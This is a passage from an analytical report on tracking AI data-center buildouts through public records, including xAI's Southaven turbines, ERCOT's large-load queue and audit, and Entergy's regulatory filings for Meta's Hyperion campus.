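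| Memphis, July 2, 2025 | 24 | 15 | Images of the site | Unknown |
| Southaven, August 29, 2025 | 18 | 0 | Overflight on October 31 | 63 days |
| Southaven, about December 18, 2025 | 27 | 0 | Emails and satellite images in the notice of February 13 | About 57 days |
| Southaven, April 14, 2026 | 33 | 0 | Satellite image in the brief of May 6 | 22 days |
| Southaven, May 9, 2026 | 57 | 0 | xAI's court filings, from June 15 | At least 37 days |
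| Southaven, about July 14, 2026 | 69 | 0 | State order of July 30 | About 16 days |

The last installation date is inferred from the deadline for shutting the newest turbines down. They started in July 2026 and have to stop by July 14, 2027, which would be the end of their 12 months. The 63 days for the first 18 turbines run only to the day of the flight. The NAACP's notice, which presented the photographs, emails and capacities together, came 105 days later.

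The lags shortened mainly because of the lawsuit. Once the case was under way, the NAACP's lawyers had a reason to keep buying recent images, and xAI had to give the court its own account of when turbines arrived. A rival can't count on every site having a local opponent with lawyers.

The most detailed evidence came from emails obtained through public-records requests. They give turbine models and ratings, and the date each of the first 18 turbines reached the site. MDEQ had this information because it asked the consultant for updates several times in 2025. If an agency doesn't ask and the company doesn't have to report anything, there may be no emails to request. The emails can also be wrong, like the one that described a plan for 17 turbines when 18 had already arrived.

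Aerial photographs don't depend on the company's statements, but only a thermal camera can show whether a turbine is running. On the flight of October 31, 2025, one detected heat from at least nine of the 18 turbines, five of the smallest model and four larger ones. At full output, those nine would have produced 153 to 165 MW, less than half of the 354 MW that the consultant reported for all 18 that November. A thermal image shows only the minimum number of turbines running at one moment. The consultant reported all 18 in operation by December 11.

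### What the permits alone would have told a rival

A rival who read only air permits would have found nothing about the Memphis site before January 3, 2025. The application available from that date gave the correct address and a capacity of 247 MW, but under a name that the rival would still have had to connect with xAI. It left out 20 of the 35 turbines seen in the aerial photographs three months later.

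The Southaven permit file was much better evidence of the project's size. In summer 2025 xAI was discussing a 1.2 GW plant with MDEQ, and the application of August 22 named the site and an xAI employee. A rival who found the application could have known within weeks of the first turbine's arrival that xAI wanted a very large power plant there. Anyone following the state's public notices would have seen the draft permit by January 16, 2026.

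The same file would have badly misled a rival about when the turbines would start running. It implied that none would run before the permit was issued in March 2026, but xAI had the first three on site seven months earlier and was running 18 by December 2025. In late July 2026, almost a year after the first turbines arrived, xAI was still waiting for permanent turbines. If xAI had promised to run no more than 300 MW of its own turbines before spring 2026, it would have broken that promise even though the permits were consistent with it.

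Musk's posts were a better guide to timing. On January 17, 2026, he wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operating as the first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. The first claim is doubtful on this evidence, because the Southaven turbines could then supply only about half a gigawatt and the rest would have had to come from elsewhere. His forecast was more accurate, since the turbines' capacity had reached at least 1,445 MW by June.

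The permit application was still useful for finding the plant, which is in a different state from the cluster and belongs to a company with a different name. With the address, a rival could have bought satellite images from August 2025 onward and counted the turbines without waiting for a lawsuit.

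## Requests to connect to the grid

xAI avoided a wait for grid power by bringing its own turbines to Southaven. Most developers still ask to connect to the public grid, often years before they expect to draw power from it. A data center does this through a large-load request, while a power plant that wants to supply the grid files a generator request. Grid operators generally list generator requests one by one, with a size and a county, but they publish most large-load requests only as totals, without names. An outsider can therefore find out much more about new power plants than about the data centers that will use their electricity.

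### How a power plant gets connected

A company that wants to build a power plant applies to the grid operator, pays a deposit and usually has to show that it controls the land. The operator then studies how the plant would affect the network and which lines or substations would need upgrading. Under Order 2023, a rule of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), operators study many requests together and give priority to projects that are ready. Once the company knows its share of the upgrade costs, it either signs an interconnection agreement or withdraws.

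FERC requires operators to publish a list of these requests. The list gives each request's maximum output, county and state, substation or line, planned date and status, but it generally omits the applicant's name until there is a signed agreement. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, publishes such a list. FERC has little authority over the Texas operator, ERCOT, but ERCOT's monthly report also lists generator projects with their county, fuel and capacity. ERCOT had 1,949 active generator requests in June 2026, totaling 462.8 GW, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by its chief executive to the Texas Senate.

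Some power plants in the grid connection queue are meant for AI clusters. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) reports 14 GW of new requests in ERCOT in the two weeks to July 10, almost all of it gas. A large gas plant planned beside land that a shell company has just bought is worth investigating. However, most gas plants serve ordinary customers, and on-site power that never feeds the grid may not appear in the queue.

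Only 13% of the generating capacity that entered the connection queue between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and three quarters had been withdrawn. These figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as cited in Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), a company blog post. Another 549 GW had a draft or signed agreement but was not yet running, so an agreement doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built.

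### How a data center gets connected

Texas has had a separate process for large loads since 2022, at first an interim one. Its utility commission approved permanent rules in May 2025, as ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) explains. Until mid-2026, a site of 75 MW or more went through these steps one project at a time:

1. The developer tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when.
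2. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the results.
3. The developer signs an agreement with the utility, posts financial security and tells the utility to start building the connection.
4. ERCOT includes the site in a quarterly study of whether the grid will stay stable.
5. ERCOT approves the site to energise.

The public can see how many megawatts of requests are at each stage. In April 2026, besides the 321 GW without studies, ERCOT was reviewing 93.7 GW, and another 22 GW had met the requirements that follow the review, according to Data Center Frontier. ERCOT had approved a further 3.2 GW that was not yet operating.

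PJM has no comparable queue for large loads, because developers apply to the local utility. Utilities report their expected growth to PJM, which publishes the totals for each utility's area in its annual load forecast. Individual sites sometimes become public when they need new transmission equipment. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, presents planned substations at PJM's public planning meetings, and its slides often give the county, the requested date and a rough size for an unnamed data center customer. With patience, a reader can therefore use grid records to learn more about a single site in Virginia than about one in Texas.

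Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area and much of West Texas, publishes totals for its large-load requests. On September 30, 2026, it had 795 requests, with 293 GW from data centers and 19 GW from industry, according to Nexithon Technologies. The combined 312 GW is more than nine times its network's record demand of 33.3 GW.

| Organization | Generator requests | Large-load requests |
|---|---|---|
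| ERCOT | Each project, with county, capacity, fuel and planned date | Totals by stage, type and year |
| PJM | Each project, with county, capacity, fuel and status | Forecast totals by utility area; some unnamed sites in planning slides |
| Oncor | Included in ERCOT's list | Number of requests, total size by type, deposits held |

### The Texas queue since 2024

ERCOT's large-load queue has grown almost eightfold in 19 months. The first two figures below come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the later ones come from ERCOT. The last column compares each total with 85.5 GW, the Texas grid's record peak demand from August 2023 until the summer of 2026.

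| Date | Large-load requests | Compared with the 2023 peak |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 times |
| November 2025 | About 226 GW | 2.6 times |
| March 2026 | 410 GW | 4.8 times |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | 5.5 times |
| July 28, 2026 | About 498 GW | 5.8 times |

The July figure is the sum of the categories in a chart by Vegas that covers 688 projects. ERCOT set a record peak of 91.1 GW on July 22, according to Nexithon Technologies, so requests were about 5.5 times that peak.

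These totals vary by source. Oncor alone has more requests than the 688 in ERCOT's chart, probably because some have not yet reached ERCOT. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports 1,800 waiting projects.

### Why 1.3% is not a completion rate

The 5.9 GW in operation in April was 1.3% of the queue. The share of requests that eventually lead to a working data center could be higher, mainly because most of the requests are new. Suppose developers request 1 GW in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 GW in the next four, and build every site exactly four years after requesting the power. At the end of the fifth year, only 1 GW of the 31 GW requested is running, or 3%, even though every site will be built.

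Withdrawals distort the ratio in the opposite direction. When a developer cancels, its request leaves the queue, so the total no longer includes that failure. ERCOT reported that cancellations had slightly reduced the queue in early 2026.

The two numbers also measure different things. A request gives the size that a site may reach as late as 2033, while ERCOT's figure for operating load is the sum of each site's highest demand so far. The difference can be large. Nexithon Technologies puts energised load at 10 GW in Oncor's territory alone, which is more than ERCOT's figure for the whole state a few months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the 10 GW includes capacity that those sites have permission to use but don't use yet.

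A real completion rate would follow the requests from one period until each was either built or withdrawn, as the 13% for generators roughly does. It is too early to calculate one for Texas data centers, because a gigawatt site can take more than three years to build. Even if all 9.1 GW that ERCOT had approved by April 2026 came from the 63 GW in the queue at the end of 2024, 14% of that queue would have been approved after 16 months.

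### Ghost demand

Much of the queue is ghost demand, meaning requests for projects that are unlikely to be built, partly because filing has been easy. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company needed only to fill out an information form to get in line. The article quotes Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy business group, on speculators who joined the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build a data center. A speculator may hope to sell land for more once the land has a place in line.

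Serious developers also have good reason to file more requests than they need. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW site, and any given location has a 30% chance of getting power in time. With one request, the developer has a 30% chance of success. With five requests in different places, and if the chances are independent, it becomes:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Texas now sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, so the five requests would cost at least $500,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions. The utilities would record 2,500 MW of demand, although the developer meant to build only 500 MW. Each utility might believe it had a serious customer, and would be partly right, because the developer does intend to build, but only one of the five projects.

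People in the industry commonly estimate that there are five to ten times as many requests as real projects. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the utilities can match the requests to one another, and Boms says that ERCOT has no exact number either. Howland (2026) reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that the chief executive of the power company Vistra told investors in November that queues were overstated "across the country and especially in ERCOT". His view deserves some weight because a company that sells electricity would normally want investors to expect high demand.

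### What one request should change

A worked example shows how little a single request proves. Suppose that one request in eight is real, which is within the industry's range. The odds that a given request will lead to a data center are then 1 to 7, or 12.5%. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of real projects with this evidence ÷ share of ghost requests with it)

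The shares in the table are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method.

| Evidence added | Real projects that have it | Ghost requests that have it | Chance that the project is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Deposit | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Control of the site | 90% | 45% | 46% |
| Signed grid agreement | 80% | 16% | 81% |

Site control adds the least because an option on farmland is cheap and many speculators have one. A signed agreement adds the most because the developer takes on real costs. The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so the final figure is too high if they overlap. For example, if everyone who pays the deposit already controls the land, site control adds nothing and the figure drops from 81% to 68%.

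A rival developer also has to work out who filed a request. ERCOT's queue grew by 64 GW between March and June 2026, equivalent to about 88 projects of average size. If the developer thought there was a 20% chance that a particular competitor had filed one of them, any single anonymous request would have a 1 in 440 chance of being the competitor's. The total would not reveal the competitor's request either, because a count of 88 could easily vary by about nine by chance. A deposit or a signed agreement makes it more likely that somebody will build, but the developer still needs a name or an address to connect the site with the competitor.

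### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to separate real projects from speculative requests. The law covers new or expanded connections above 75 MW, although the utility commission can set a different threshold (ERCOT, 2026). A developer has to show that it controls the site and tell the utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere that could lead it to change or drop this one. Under the rules, developers are also asked about their progress with permits, plans for buying power, and backup generation.

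The question about similar requests addresses the case of a developer who files five requests for one site. If all five are in Texas and the developer answers honestly, ERCOT can count them as one project. But a Texas utility has no good way to check the answer against requests in Ohio or Virginia, because those are also not public. Officials could also use the information on backup generation to compare a developer's grid request with its air permits and question any large differences.

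Under the Texas commission's draft rules, a developer that abandoned a request would get back only 20% of the security remaining after the utility recovered its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. To get a full refund, the developer would have to operate for five years at the peak demand in its contract. That condition would discourage developers from requesting 1 GW when they expect to use 600 MW, so the size of a developer's request would also become better evidence of the power it plans to use.

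### Batch Zero

In June 2026 the Texas commission approved a new way of studying large loads. Under the old system, each new request could make the previous project's study out of date. ERCOT will now study many projects together, starting with a round called Batch Zero, and divide the available grid capacity among them. According to ERCOT (2026), it is the first US grid operator to do this for large users.

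According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, ERCOT sorts the projects into three classes. "Base load" has already been studied enough to connect, "studied load" will be part of the Batch Zero study, and everything else has to wait for a later round. The study will determine how many megawatts each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032.

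To take part, most projects needed a qualifying grid study from the old process. Most developers also had to submit a technical model of how their site would behave on the grid and post security of $50,000 per megawatt. By July 28, the study requirement alone had removed 274 GW, more than half of the queue. Another 20 GW dropped out because the developers did not send a model in time, which left about 205 GW in 326 projects eligible.

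A project without a study may still be real, since a developer that filed in spring 2026 was unlikely to finish one by the July deadline. The 47 projects that had a study but whose developers sent no model, about 13% of those with studies, are more suspicious, although some developers may have missed the deadline. The models are a poor test of whether a project is serious, because only about 18% of the first 290 passed ERCOT's initial review and its rules give developers 24 days to fix any deficiency.

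Oncor entered 45 GW into Batch Zero, about one seventh of the 312 GW in its queue in September. That fits the industry's estimate of ghost demand well, but it is only weak support for the estimate because late filers explain some of the difference between the two figures.

The deposit deters speculators much more than AI developers. For a 1 GW site it comes to $50 million, which few landowners could risk, but that is only 0.25% of the reported $20 billion cost of a cluster like xAI's in Southaven. A rich developer could still pay to hold a place at two or three sites and decide later. Once the speculators have gone, such developers would make up more of the remaining duplicate requests, so a rival would still have to be careful about treating a funded request as a decision to build.

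### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the state's grid connection queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving large data centers to start drawing power from the grid.

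ERCOT (2026) presented its plan to the commission on August 20. It would check each project that had not yet energised against the rules for its class, inspect some sites and disqualify any developer that did not answer. It could ask for the following evidence:

| Claim | Documents ERCOT may request |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the site | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option |
| It has ordered equipment with long delivery times | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
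| It has a builder | Signed construction contract |
| It has a user for the power | Binding contract with the final customer |
| It has disclosed its affiliates | Organization chart and ownership documents |

The contract with the final customer is the most useful of these for identifying a cluster, because it could show ERCOT which AI company, if any, is behind a site, or at least which cloud company.

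The audit's early results suggest that projects in Batch Zero are more serious than those in the queue as a whole. ERCOT sent questions about 465 loads and received answers for 433, covering about 177 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies. It received answers for all 245 loads of 75 MW or more. The answers show that someone still wants to keep each of these projects in the study, but they don't prove the projects are real, since answering was the only way to stay in.

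ERCOT also had to send further questions to 80% of those it reviewed. Common problems were missing proof of site control, doubtful equipment orders and unclear relationships between affiliates. ERCOT has had trouble finding out who owns projects, even though it can exclude them, and this makes duplicates harder to identify. The answers came from 257 developers, or about 1.7 loads each, but if several of those developers share an owner, the average per owner is higher.

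The outcome is still undecided in early December 2026. On December 10, a week before the commission meets, ERCOT is due to file two reports, one on whether projects meet the rules and one on their effects on communities. ERCOT had planned to deliver the results of the Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, but said in August that it did not yet know how the delay would affect that date.

The pause also makes the figures for operating load harder to interpret. In August, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency sites, with a planned peak of 6.6 GW, had finished every step except ERCOT's final approval. Little growth in energised load that autumn might have suggested that construction had slowed, when some sites were only waiting for the audit to end.

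ERCOT's stability studies are a better guide to the near future than its queue. In August, ERCOT expected six large loads, totaling about 2 GW, to energise in the first quarter of 2027. Another 17, totaling 6.9 GW, were candidates for the second quarter. Together, these 8.8 GW are less than 2% of the July queue, but their energisation dates are only months away.

### Federal rules

Federal policy could change what outsiders learn in the rest of the country. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider rules for loads above 20 MW that connect directly to the interstate transmission network. The proposal included deposits, proof that a project is ready and penalties for withdrawing, much like the rules for generators. These terms would reduce the number of requests for projects that are never built. Outsiders would benefit far more from a public list of large-load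 requests, with the size and county of each, like the one FERC already requires for generators. In a rate case involving Dominion, described in Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*, Virginia's state energy office has asked for large loads to be studied in groups.

FERC has a separate proceeding on whether large computing sites could destabilize the grid. In July 2026 it ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, to produce standards for such sites by the end of the year (Henry and Quigley, 2026, *Texas RE Update*). These standards would also apply in Texas. NERC has also proposed new criteria for which companies must register with it. It publishes its register, so if the final criteria include data centers, the public could gain a national list of companies responsible for large sites, though some of those listed might be shell companies.

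### What the public will see

Most of the new information in Texas will stay with the utilities, ERCOT and the commission.

| Information | What the public can expect |
|---|---|
| Similar requests elsewhere | Totals at most |
| Land, equipment and customer contracts | A summary of how many projects passed |
| Projects that did not answer the community review | Names only in a confidential version of the report |
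| Water use, electricity demand and noise | Details of a project if its developer agrees |
| Grid upgrades needed for Batch Zero | A transmission plan, expected in fall 2027 |

The audit found 33 projects of more than 1 GW each, which together make up 36% of the capacity covered. Requests in West Texas total 73 GW. A rival can learn from these totals that a few dozen gigawatt-scale sites have passed the first checks, but not which of its competitors, if any, is behind them.

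The transmission plan may be more useful for locating projects. ERCOT expects it to cover the whole batch, and a plan for new lines and substations usually shows roughly where the demand will be. A reader could compare those places with nearby land purchases and air permits. But the plan will arrive late for anyone who wants early warning, because developers had to file for Batch Zero more than a year earlier.

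ERCOT has also asked developers to let it publish their answers to the audit (KWBU, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed (Foxhall, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*, 2026). A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a developer has something unusual to hide.

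## Power contracts and utility cases: Meta in Louisiana

ERCOT publishes very little about individual sites, but in Louisiana a utility that wants to build power plants for one data center has to defend the plan before state regulators in a case with a public file. Entergy Louisiana has filed two applications since October 2024, asking regulators to approve a total of ten gas plants to serve Hyperion, Meta's site in Richland Parish. The first application revealed the site's location and rough size five weeks before Meta announced the project.

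### Why Entergy has to justify the plants

In most of Texas, competing companies build power plants at their own risk. Entergy has a monopoly in its part of Louisiana, and the Louisiana Public Service Commission sets its rates so that it can recover reasonable costs and earn a return on its investments. If Entergy built a plant for one customer who then left, the utility's 1.1 million other customers could have to pay for it. A 1983 commission order therefore requires a utility to show that a new plant serves the "public convenience and necessity". Hearing the arguments can take eight months, according to the commission's *Undocketed Technical Conference* (2026).

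The utility makes its case mainly through written testimony, in which its witnesses explain how much power the customer needs, when the need begins, and why existing plants can't meet it. Other parties may then question the utility and file their own testimony. In the first Meta case, they sent more than 1,400 requests for information, and a three-day hearing produced about 100 exhibits, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Entergy also filed its contract with Meta to justify the plants, but did not ask the commission to approve the contract.

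The load forecast in such a case comes from the customer. Burgess (2026), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, criticizes Entergy for relying on Meta's projection in the second case without testing a lower one. He testified for the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which both opposed the plan. If he is right, the forecast shows what Meta told Entergy and is not independent evidence of what Meta will use.

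The contract is still much better evidence than a large-load request. Meta has to pay minimum monthly charges that Entergy set high enough to cover the plants' fixed costs during the contract's first term, and the parent company guarantees the payments. A developer would be unlikely to accept those terms for a site it might not build. But at the forecast load Meta would pay more than the minimum, so it could still save money by leaving part of Hyperion empty and using less power.

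### What the file showed before Meta's announcement

Entergy filed its first application on October 30, 2024, under docket U-37425. It described the project as "a significant customer project in north Louisiana" and called the buyer "the Customer". On an earnings call the next day, Entergy mentioned only "the new customer in Louisiana". An analyst on the call asked about the "industrial project in Northern Louisiana", according to Refinitiv's *Entergy Corp Q3 2024 Earnings Call Summary* (2024).

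The public pages were more informative. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* used them to report that the customer was building a data center at Holly Ridge, that Entergy planned a 1,500 MW gas plant next to it and a 754 MW plant in south Louisiana, and that the customer also wanted 1,500 MW of solar power. The story was out by November 19, when *Louisiana Planning Massive ‘Mystery’ Data Center* (Ionescu, 2024) summarized it. The table compares these details with Meta's announcement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Picks Northeast Louisiana as AI Optimized Data Center Site* (2024) and States Newsroom's *Meta plans $10B data center with 500 jobs in NE Louisiana* (2024).

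| | Filings, October–November 2024 | Announcement, December 4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "The Customer" | Meta |
| Place | On or beside Franklin Farms, a state-owned site of 1,400 acres | Franklin Farms |
| Investment | At least $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Jobs | 300 to 500 | At least 500 |
| Dates | Gas plants due in December 2028 and December 2029 | Construction continues through 2030 |

A rival who read the file in early November 2024 could have worked out that someone was planning a cluster of one gigawatt or more in Richland Parish. Few companies could pay for that, and the request for solar power suggested one with climate targets, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. The rival would have needed other evidence to identify Meta.

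Entergy publishes a long-term resource plan every few years, but Entergy (2026) told a newspaper that its 2023 plan did not include Meta's load. For Hyperion, the application was therefore a much earlier sign of the plants than the utility's routine planning.

### What Entergy redacted

Louisiana officials had signed secrecy agreements about the project, and Entergy kept the most useful numbers out of the public file. Kunkel (2025) testified for the same two groups in the first case, and the public version of her *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* shows what was disclosed and what was withheld.

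| Subject | Public | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | Capacity, location, planned dates, total cost of $3.2 billion | Details of the cost |
| Data center | Location; owner, after the announcement | Load in MW; share of Entergy's total sales |
| Contract | Length, extensions, notice period | Main payment terms |
| Change of February 12, 2025 | Meta had increased its load | The size of the increase |

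Entergy used two levels of secrecy. People who signed a confidentiality agreement could read "Highly Sensitive Protected Material". A stricter level, "Attorney's Eyes Only", excluded ten of those people, most of them from nonprofits, according to *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know* (Arbaje, 2025). A rival developer could ask to join a case, as Walmart did in this one, but it would have to sign the same agreement, and the stricter level would probably keep its staff from seeing the most useful documents.

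The contract's public terms imply its start date. The first term was to last 15 years and end on November 30, 2041, with up to three extensions of five years each. It would therefore start on December 1, 2026, two years before the first gas plant was due. Anyone could calculate this date in April 2025, when Kunkel filed her testimony, but it was provisional because Meta and Entergy were renegotiating the contract to cover the larger load.

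Redaction can also be careless. The public version of Burgess's testimony omits the combined capacity of three batteries, but a table two pages later lists them at 200, 200 and 360 MW, a total of 760 MW. The same table gives the capacities and target dates of the new gas plants. Its footnotes cite tables that Entergy had labeled highly sensitive as the source of those figures, although not every number in such a table is necessarily secret. It can therefore be worth reading an opponent's testimony as well as the utility's.

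### 2,262 MW of plants for about 2,600 MW of load

The three gas plants in the first case have a capacity of 754 MW each, 2,262 MW in total. Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the data center's load at roughly 2,600 MW in May 2025 and warned that Meta might already have planned a larger one. The plants would cover at most 87% of the estimated 2,600 MW.

A reserve margin is the extra capacity that a utility must have in case plants fail or demand is higher than expected. It makes the required capacity larger than the load. With a margin of 10%, chosen here for illustration:

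2,600 MW × 1.10 = 2,860 MW

That is about 600 MW more than the three plants can supply. Entergy can buy the missing capacity from other companies, and the settlement leaves those purchases for later approval. Estimating the load from the plants' capacity, with an allowance for the margin but not the purchases, would give 2,056 MW, which is 21% too low.

The plants also serve other customers. Under the settlement they are "system resources", so they feed the grid, and Hyperion draws its power from it through its own six substations. Only two of the plants will be beside the data center. The settlement puts the third in Killona, near New Orleans, although S&P Global placed it north of Baton Rouge.

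Entergy and Kunkel disagree about how much other customers will need the plants. Entergy argued that if Meta left in 2041, the plants could replace four gas units that Entergy would otherwise have to build between 2041 and 2044. Kunkel objects that those units do not appear in Entergy's 2023 resource plan and that Entergy did no modeling to show a need for them. The dispute matters for estimating Hyperion's size because, if Kunkel is right, Entergy would have little reason to build the plants except for Meta.

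Finally, the load can grow after the utility has chosen its plants. When Meta increased its load in February 2025, Entergy proposed more transmission equipment but still asked for the same three gas plants. A rival tracking only the plants' capacity would have missed the increase.

### Approval, and what Entergy reports afterwards

Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association signed a settlement on July 11, 2025. The commission approved the plants on August 20, after a discussion that takes up 89 pages of the official transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025).

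Filings continued after the vote. Entergy has to report on the plants' cost and schedule every quarter, and in May 2026 it reported a cost of $4.4 billion for the plants and lines, almost 12% above the original estimate. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one plant was over budget. In January the two opposing groups had asked the commission, in a *Motion for Investigation* (2026), to look into Meta's new way of financing the site. A rival can use such filings to follow a project's progress and sometimes changes in who pays for it.

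The settlement also requires Entergy to report Meta's actual power use and peak demand each year. Those figures could show whether Meta was keeping a promise to stay below a certain size, but the settlement forbids sharing them with anyone except the commission's staff and its delegates.

Entergy will install equipment at Hyperion's substation to detect disturbances, and it must publish an annual report on any serious ones. That report might give a faint sign of training. When thousands of chips work on one job, they tend to start and pause together, so the site's demand can swing sharply. Arbaje describes a data center whose load jumped from 6 to 30 MW in about a quarter of a second. Rapid swings in Entergy's report would point to training, but their absence would prove little, since batteries or software can smooth the load.

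### The expansion of 2026

Entergy applied for seven more gas plants on March 25, 2026. The legal notice in the Madison Journal mentions only "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana". Meta and Entergy announced the deal two days later. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum 2026) describes it as more than triple the initial plan. Outsiders thus had a two-day head start, compared with 35 days in 2024.

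The customer this time is Evest LLC, while the first contract is with Laidley LLC. Meta owns both. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026) describes "Project Evest" as a second data center beside the first. Someone who searched the commission's files only for Laidley, or only under the old docket number, could have missed Project Evest.

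| | First case, U-37425 | Expansion, U-37882 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Laidley LLC | Evest LLC |
| Filed | October 30, 2024 | March 25, 2026 |
| Gas plants | 3, totaling 2,262 MW | 7, totaling 5,278 MW |
| Plants due | December 2028 to December 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |
| First contract term | 15 years | 20 years |
| Maximum load | Redacted | Redacted |
| Decision | Approved August 20, 2025 | Vote due December 16, 2026 |

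Ten plants would have a combined capacity of 7.54 GW. Meta's plan for 5 GW of IT power would mean 6 to 7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. With the same 10% margin as before, Entergy would need 6.6 to 7.7 GW of capacity. The plants' combined capacity falls within that range, so it is a better guide to the load than in the first case. Part of the match may be coincidence, since Entergy is also adding batteries and buying power.

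Entergy proposes to spread the cost of the four Richland units over 20 years, the length of Meta's contract, but the cost of the three Pointe Coupee units over 32 years. So it probably expects other customers to need the Pointe Coupee units after the contract ends.

The plants' due dates are weak evidence of when the first chips will run. According to Burgess, the new data center's load will grow in stages until September 2031, three months after the last plant is due. In his calculations, the 20-year term ends in 2048, which implies that it starts in about 2028, two years before the first of the seven plants is due. Entergy has redacted its plan for supplying the site in between.

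Entergy wants the commission to handle the expansion under the state's Lightning Initiative, which would let the company skip competitive bidding. The commission took the first step toward this in April by a vote of 4 to 1, according to The Center Square. Entergy would still need certification, and the fast track may not save much time. If the commission votes on December 16, the case will have taken 266 days, compared with 294 for the first one.

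An administrative law judge recommended that parties be allowed to subpoena information on the project's jobs and power demand, but the commission rejected this by 3 to 1 in August (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The order would have made Meta disclose how it calculated its electricity needs (Font, 2026, *‘LaPolitics’ Q&A*). Opponents have since taken the matter to court, and Arbaje (2026) argues their side in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*. In early December they also asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

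### Power purchase agreements

Entergy's contract obliges it to deliver power to a particular site. A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output, often does nothing of the kind. Many of these contracts are purely financial. The plant sells its electricity on the local market, and the buyer and seller settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price:

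payment to the plant = (fixed price − market price) × electricity sold

If the fixed price is $60 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $45, the buyer pays the plant $15. If the market price rises to $75, the plant pays the buyer $15. The buyer's data centers still buy electricity from their local utilities, so the plant can be in another state. The buyer's costs become more predictable, and it usually gets the right to claim the plant's clean energy.

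Outsiders learn of these contracts in several ways:

- Companies announce many of them, typically with the plant's name, its capacity and the length of the contract.
- A seller listed on a US stock exchange has to file a contract that is material to its business, but it may black out terms such as the price. For a buyer as large as Meta, a single contract is rarely material.
- Companies that sell wholesale power report their contracts to FERC every quarter, with the buyer and the delivery point. That point is often near the plant, which is no help in finding the data center.

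Under the settlement, Meta's 1,500 MW of solar power could come from a grid zone that covers parts of Louisiana and Texas, so the solar farms' locations would not reveal that the site is in Richland Parish. Counting the solar capacity would also inflate an estimate of the site's size. Adding it to the capacity of the first three gas plants gives 3,762 MW, 45% more than the load that Arbaje reported.

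Nuclear contracts attract more attention, but they can be just as uninformative about where a cluster is. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, 1,121 MW, for 20 years from 2027. The plant's owner, Constellation, will keep feeding the power into the regional grid, so the contract is not evidence of a new gigawatt cluster near Clinton. The expansion deal in Louisiana may also pay for more output from Waterford 3, a nuclear plant in the south of the state, according to Louisiana Economic Development. That plant's location would not connect it with Hyperion.

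Amazon's agreement with Talen Energy, by contrast, began with a specific site. In March 2024 Talen announced that it had sold Amazon a data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and would supply the campus with up to 960 MW. The campus was to take power directly from the plant, so the grid operator had to ask FERC to approve a change to the plant's connection agreement. The filing identified the site and proposed raising its permitted load from 300 to 480 MW. FERC rejected it in November 2024. In June 2025 the companies signed a larger contract, for 1,920 MW delivered over the grid. Talen may now send some of that power to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, so the new total no longer indicates the eventual size of the campus beside the plant.

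## Zoning, building permits and tax incentives: Stargate in Abilene

City and county records always concern the site itself, unlike power purchase agreements, and they cover buildings and money, which air permits and grid requests mostly leave out. In Abilene these records go back to December 2021, more than three years before OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate on January 21, 2025. By the end of 2024 a rival could have used them to learn where the campus was, who was developing it and how large it might become, but the first link to OpenAI came from the press.

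### What each record contains

| Record | Usual contents | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning case | Boundaries and area of the land, proposed use, applicant | Power demand, user |
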